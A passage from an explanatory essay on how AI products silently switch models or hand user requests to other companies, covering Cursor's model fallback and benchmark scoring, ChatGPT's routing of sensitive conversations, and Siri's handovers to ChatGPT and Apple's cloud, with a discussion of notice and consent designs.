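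Cursor pointed out in its reply that Anthropic, not Cursor, decided when to switch models. But the billing breakdown shows that Cursor knew about the switch, at least by the time it prepared the bill. Cursor charged the correct rate for each model, so customers weren't overpaying, and it logged a request for an indicator. In the meantime, programmers deciding whether to trust a piece of code had to use the bill to work out which model had written it.

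Professional testers had a similar problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded switches between models in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

The distinction made a large difference to some scores. In tests by the firm Vals AI, Fable 5 scored 93.2% on the science questions in GPQA when Opus 4.8 answered the ones that Fable's classifiers blocked, but 55.6% when every blocked question counted as a failure. Opus therefore supplied roughly four in ten of the right answers behind a score published under Fable's name. This also means that Opus answered those questions well, so a user who received its answers would usually have lost no accuracy.

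The weaker model may make more of a difference on longer tasks. In a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 17.6% of those where Opus stepped in. The two groups contained different tasks, so Opus may not account for the whole gap.

Better tools can make such switches easy to find. Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, can list every test item where a fallback occurred. Cursor could presumably use the same kind of data to label its answers.

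### ChatGPT and sensitive conversations

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies came from another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing the system, that the system chose a model separately for each message, and that the change was temporary.

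OpenAI said it switched models because its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently, which matters a great deal when someone may be in danger. But many users had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth, and for them a more careful reply in a different tone was a loss. They also hadn't agreed to the switch. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users had to suspect a switch before they would ask.

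A notice would have been harder to write here than for a coding request. A person who has just described a terrible week might take "We've moved you to another model because this conversation seems sensitive" as a rebuke, or stop talking. That is a fair reason not to announce the cause in the middle of the conversation, but a company could still show a small label with the model's name. Curious users could then see that the model had changed without reading a comment on their state of mind. A label would also help when the system was wrong, for example if it misclassified a scene from someone's novel as a confession.

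In October 2025 OpenAI began sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that it had updated to recognise distress. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users can no longer choose the model that the system had been switching them away from. Anthropic promises to notify users of its own apps every time its classifiers cause a switch, while OpenAI's October 2025 commitment to users of its apps covers only those who ask.

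### An older model behind the voice

Users can also be wrong about which model they are using even when the company hasn't changed it. Willison (2026) wrote in April that many people probably didn't realise ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the text version. At the time, the voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. He wrote that people naturally expect an AI they can speak with to be "the smartest AI".

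Willison was responding to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had described the growing gap between two of the company's products. The free voice mode failed at very simple questions, while the most expensive coding model could spend an hour reorganising a large program. Karpathy thought coding had improved faster partly because computers can check whether code works, which makes training easier, and partly because businesses pay more for it. By that explanation, the voice model was old because OpenAI had put its effort elsewhere. Speed may have been another reason.

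These are ordinary business reasons, and a company doesn't have to run its best model everywhere. But both models were called ChatGPT, so someone who had seen the text version solve a difficult problem could reasonably trust the voice version with a similar one. Someone who had only tried the voice version could conclude that AI was much less capable than it was. Asking for the knowledge date could help identify the model, but only for people who already knew which models had which dates.

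The gap narrowed in July, when OpenAI replaced this voice mode with GPT-Live.

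## Asking before a request leaves the device

A handover from a phone to another company's servers changes who has the user's data, whereas Anthropic holds a question both before and after a classifier moves it from Fable to Opus. Suppose the clinic's patient asks the assistant on her phone to move her appointment to Thursday and check whether her insurance policy, which is in an email attachment, covers it. If the assistant sends the policy to another company's larger model, she may object that a company she didn't choose now has her policy number and medical exclusions, even if the model reads the policy correctly and the assistant says nothing false.

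The problem grows as assistants gain access to more data. Apple's assistant Siri needs access to the user's mail, photos, messages and calendar to run errands across apps, according to Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*. The patient never mentions a document, so if the assistant finds the policy and adds it to the request, she could agree to send a question without realising that six pages go with it.

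Siri can send requests to ChatGPT or to Apple's own server system, Private Cloud Compute. Apple requires the user's agreement for ChatGPT but doesn't ask before each use of Private Cloud Compute.

### How Siri asks about ChatGPT

Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* describes the rules for iOS 26, last year's iPhone software. The ChatGPT extension is off until the user enables it. Once it is on, if a request asks for ChatGPT by name, as in "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem," Siri sends it without asking further. Otherwise, Siri estimates whether ChatGPT "might have useful results" and, if so, asks the user whether to use it. The user can turn that question off, but Siri still asks before it sends a photo or file, according to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*.

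Treating "Ask ChatGPT" as consent is reasonable because the user has named the company's product herself. But she may not know what else will be sent with her words, so the separate question about files is useful. It would let the patient stop her policy from being sent as an attachment, but if she read an exclusion aloud, those words would still be sent.

In September 2026 Apple released iOS 27, which offers a rebuilt assistant called Siri AI as a beta, so the rules now depend on which Siri a person uses. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 includes instructions for turning on the ChatGPT extension, but secondary accounts disagree on whether the ChatGPT handover survived. Android Authority's *Siri AI Is Finally Here. Here's What It Can Actually Do* says that Siri AI "isn't routing your questions and tasks through another AI system", which is true of ordinary requests.

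| Software | Who can bring up ChatGPT | Can the user turn off confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 26 | The user or Siri | Yes, except for photos and files |
| iOS 27 without Siri AI | The user or Siri | Yes |
| iOS 27 with Siri AI | The user | No |

With Siri AI, the user has to notice that an answer is weak and think of asking ChatGPT. This makes consent clearer but probably leads to fewer useful handovers, since a patient who can't tell that Siri misread her policy has no reason to ask ChatGPT. Siri AI has larger models of its own, so it should need ChatGPT less often than the old Siri did.

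Mendes, in *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch...*, found that in a test version ChatGPT also could not see what the user had told Siri before switching. The patient would have to repeat her question, and ChatGPT wouldn't know about the symptoms she described to Siri ten minutes earlier.

Siri may come to offer other companies' models besides ChatGPT. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reports that iOS 27 contains code that would let Anthropic's Claude appear as a Siri extension. A patient who has agreed to send something to OpenAI has not agreed to send it to Anthropic, so one permission setting for all outside models would be too broad.

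### What OpenAI receives

What a "yes" means depends on whether the user has signed in to a ChatGPT account.

| | Without an account | Signed in |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The request and any attachments | The same |
| Details about the user | Time zone, country, device type, language, the feature in use and general location, but not the IP address | The same |
| Storage | OpenAI must not store the request or the answer unless the law requires it | OpenAI may log the request, attachments and session history |
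| Training | OpenAI must not train on the data | OpenAI may train on it, depending on the account's settings |

Without an account, OpenAI also receives nothing tied to the user's Apple Account.

A patient might sign in to ChatGPT in January to look back at old recipes. In October, Siri asks whether she wants to use ChatGPT for her insurance question. Apple doesn't say that this prompt mentions her account, so she would know that OpenAI may keep her policy only if she remembered signing in. A better prompt would be, "Shall I send your policy to ChatGPT? You're signed in, so OpenAI may keep a copy."

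In *Apple unintelligent for linking Siri to ChatGPT*, the advocacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project objects to the whole arrangement, arguing that customers bought into Apple's promise of privacy and that Apple risks breaking it by outsourcing to others. The confirmation answers part of this objection, because people can say no. But some may say yes because Apple is asking and they assume its standards still apply. Apple's limits on storage and training do apply without an account, but signing in replaces them with OpenAI's policies.

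### What Apple's own servers do

The new Siri is built on five models that Apple developed with Google and describes in its research announcement. Two run on the device. The smaller has 3 billion parameters, and the larger has 20 billion but uses 1 to 4 billion at a time and works only on Apple's more powerful devices. The other three run on Private Cloud Compute. The most capable of these, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tool use by agents.

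According to Apple (2026), the index that Siri searches for personal information and the tools it uses to act in apps work entirely on the device. The patient's phone would therefore find the appointment and the policy itself, but working out what the policy covers might mean sending it to a server.

Before a phone sends anything to Private Cloud Compute, it verifies the servers' identity and configuration. The servers process the data needed for the request, return the result and keep nothing. Apple designed the system so that nobody, including its own staff, can see the data, and it lets outside researchers inspect the software. This is a stronger protection than OpenAI's obligation not to store data, which OpenAI could break.

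According to Apple's research announcement, the largest model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA processors in Google Cloud, and Apple built the other four models for its own chips. Willison also places the Gemini-based models on NVIDIA hardware in Google Cloud, but Scientific American describes AFM 3 Cloud Pro as custom-built for Apple hardware, which Apple's announcement contradicts. The patient's request needs both tools and careful reading, so it could well go to Google's data centres.

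Apple still controls the software there. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says that its devices trust only software it has approved and that it keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware involved. Components that could leak data if tampered with must pass checks that rely on at least two independent suppliers. In June, Apple said it would phase in all the protections over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple also planned to update its security guide later in the year.

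Users don't learn at the time which of these machines handled a request. Apple's privacy notice of September 2026 says only that its software "may send your request to Private Cloud Compute". Users can turn on a report that covers the last 15 minutes or seven days, then export a file of the requests that left the phone, including any that went to ChatGPT. The file resembles Schmalbach's route receipt, but it is formatted for programmers, and few patients will open it. Before iOS 27, heise online's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* found that the report stayed empty for many users, for unknown reasons.

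Someone who looks this up may also get a wrong answer. The privacy page of the *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 still describes Private Cloud Compute as running on Apple's chips and doesn't mention Google Cloud.

Users also cannot restrict Siri AI to the phone. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a June 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple product manager says the company offers no way to allow only on-device features, though organisations can turn off individual features. Most people decide once, when the phone asks after the update whether to enable Siri AI, as Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* describes.

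Apple's case for not asking each time is fairly strong. If nobody can read or keep the policy, sending it to a server exposes the patient to little more risk than leaving it on her phone. A prompt also wouldn't help her judge whether the protection works. Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code, though Apple's openness lets others check its claims. Still, a small label saying "answered in the cloud" would be little trouble and would help people who don't want certain questions to leave the phone at all.

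### Many prompts or one setting

If an assistant asks before every handover, people may start to agree without reading. Some Siri users found the question a nuisance. A reader commenting on MacRumors' *Siri Can Access ChatGPT Directly With iOS 18* (2024) wanted an "always" option before the feature came out, and iDownloadBlog's *How to use ChatGPT with Siri on iPhone, iPad, and Mac* tells readers who find the confirmation unnecessary how to remove it. These anecdotes show irritation but don't measure how often people read the question before they tap.

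A single setting avoids the irritation, but people forget how they set it. The patient might turn off confirmation in March because she mostly asks about recipes. In October Siri sends her question about psychiatric cover without asking her, and she doesn't remember that she allowed it.

To compare the two with invented numbers, suppose an assistant would hand on 1,000 of a user's requests in a year, and ten of them contain something she wouldn't want to send.

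| Design | Questions she has to answer | Unwanted handovers she stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time, and she reads one question in five | 1,000 | 2 of 10 |
| One setting that allows everything | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| Ask only about sensitive requests, and she reads four questions in five | 50 | About 6 of 10 |

The last row assumes that software on the phone flags 50 requests, including eight of the ten that matter, and that she reads the questions more carefully because they are rare. To do as well with constant prompts, she would have to read nearly two-thirds of 1,000 questions. But if the software caught only two of the ten, the selective design would do no better than asking every time. The software would have to run on the phone because checking a request elsewhere would mean sending it before she had been asked.

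iOS 26 uses a crude version of this design, since it always prompts the user about photos and files but lets her skip the prompt for text. Siri AI relies less on the user's attention, because she has to name ChatGPT herself, which she can't do by tapping a button out of habit.

### What users think happens to their requests

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser. The participants thought aloud as they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out. Most pictured Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results, which was close to how it worked.

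The 20 participants gave Copilot a lot of information quickly, and many believed that more detail would produce better answers. When the researchers asked about privacy, participants were largely unconcerned, whether or not they thought the data would stay within Microsoft. Only the use of their data for advertising bothered them much. None of them asked Copilot what would happen to their data.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people don't want to be asked. One participant realised only during the interview that her search for halal restaurants could reveal her religion. Seymour and colleagues think that much of the sharing was not a fully conscious choice, and they suggest showing people what a system has received or inferred about them so that they can correct or delete it.

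The participants were using a Microsoft product built on an OpenAI model, and nothing they said suggested that they saw their relationships with the two companies differently. If users commonly see no difference, they may not realize from the prompt "Use ChatGPT?" that their data is about to go to another company under different rules.

The study can't show how people would react to a handover of medical or insurance data. The participants came from one university, their average age was 25, and the researchers chose the tasks. Nobody had to hand over an insurance policy, and the study didn't test a notice or a request for permission.

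### When a notice is enough

The patient's request involves several possible transfers, and they don't all need the same treatment.

| Step | What leaves the phone | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Search her calendar and email on the phone | Nothing | Carry on |
| Read the policy on Private Cloud Compute | The relevant part of the policy, which the servers don't keep | Explain this at set-up and label the answer |
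| Ask the clinic for a time on Thursday | Her name and the appointment details | Carry on, because she asked for this, but check before accepting a fee |
| Ask the insurer about cover | Her policy number and the treatment she is considering | Ask first, unless she told it to contact the insurer |
| Send the policy to ChatGPT | The document and the details listed above | Ask first, naming OpenAI and the document |

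The assistant can just notify the user when the recipient can use the data only to answer the request and the user has already accepted the arrangement. It needs the user's permission when the recipient could keep the data or use it for something else, unless the user has chosen that recipient and knows what it will get. For example, a user's insurer already holds her policy, but it would learn from her question about physiotherapy that she may be about to make a claim.

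ChatGPT without an account falls in between, because OpenAI must not keep the request or train on it. One setting would be enough for recipes, but for the policy the assistant should still ask, because the patient would be relying on a company's promise to protect medical information that she can't get back.

Her permission may not be enough if the policy also covers her husband and lists his exclusions. He hasn't agreed to anything, so the assistant should offer to send only the clause on physiotherapy.
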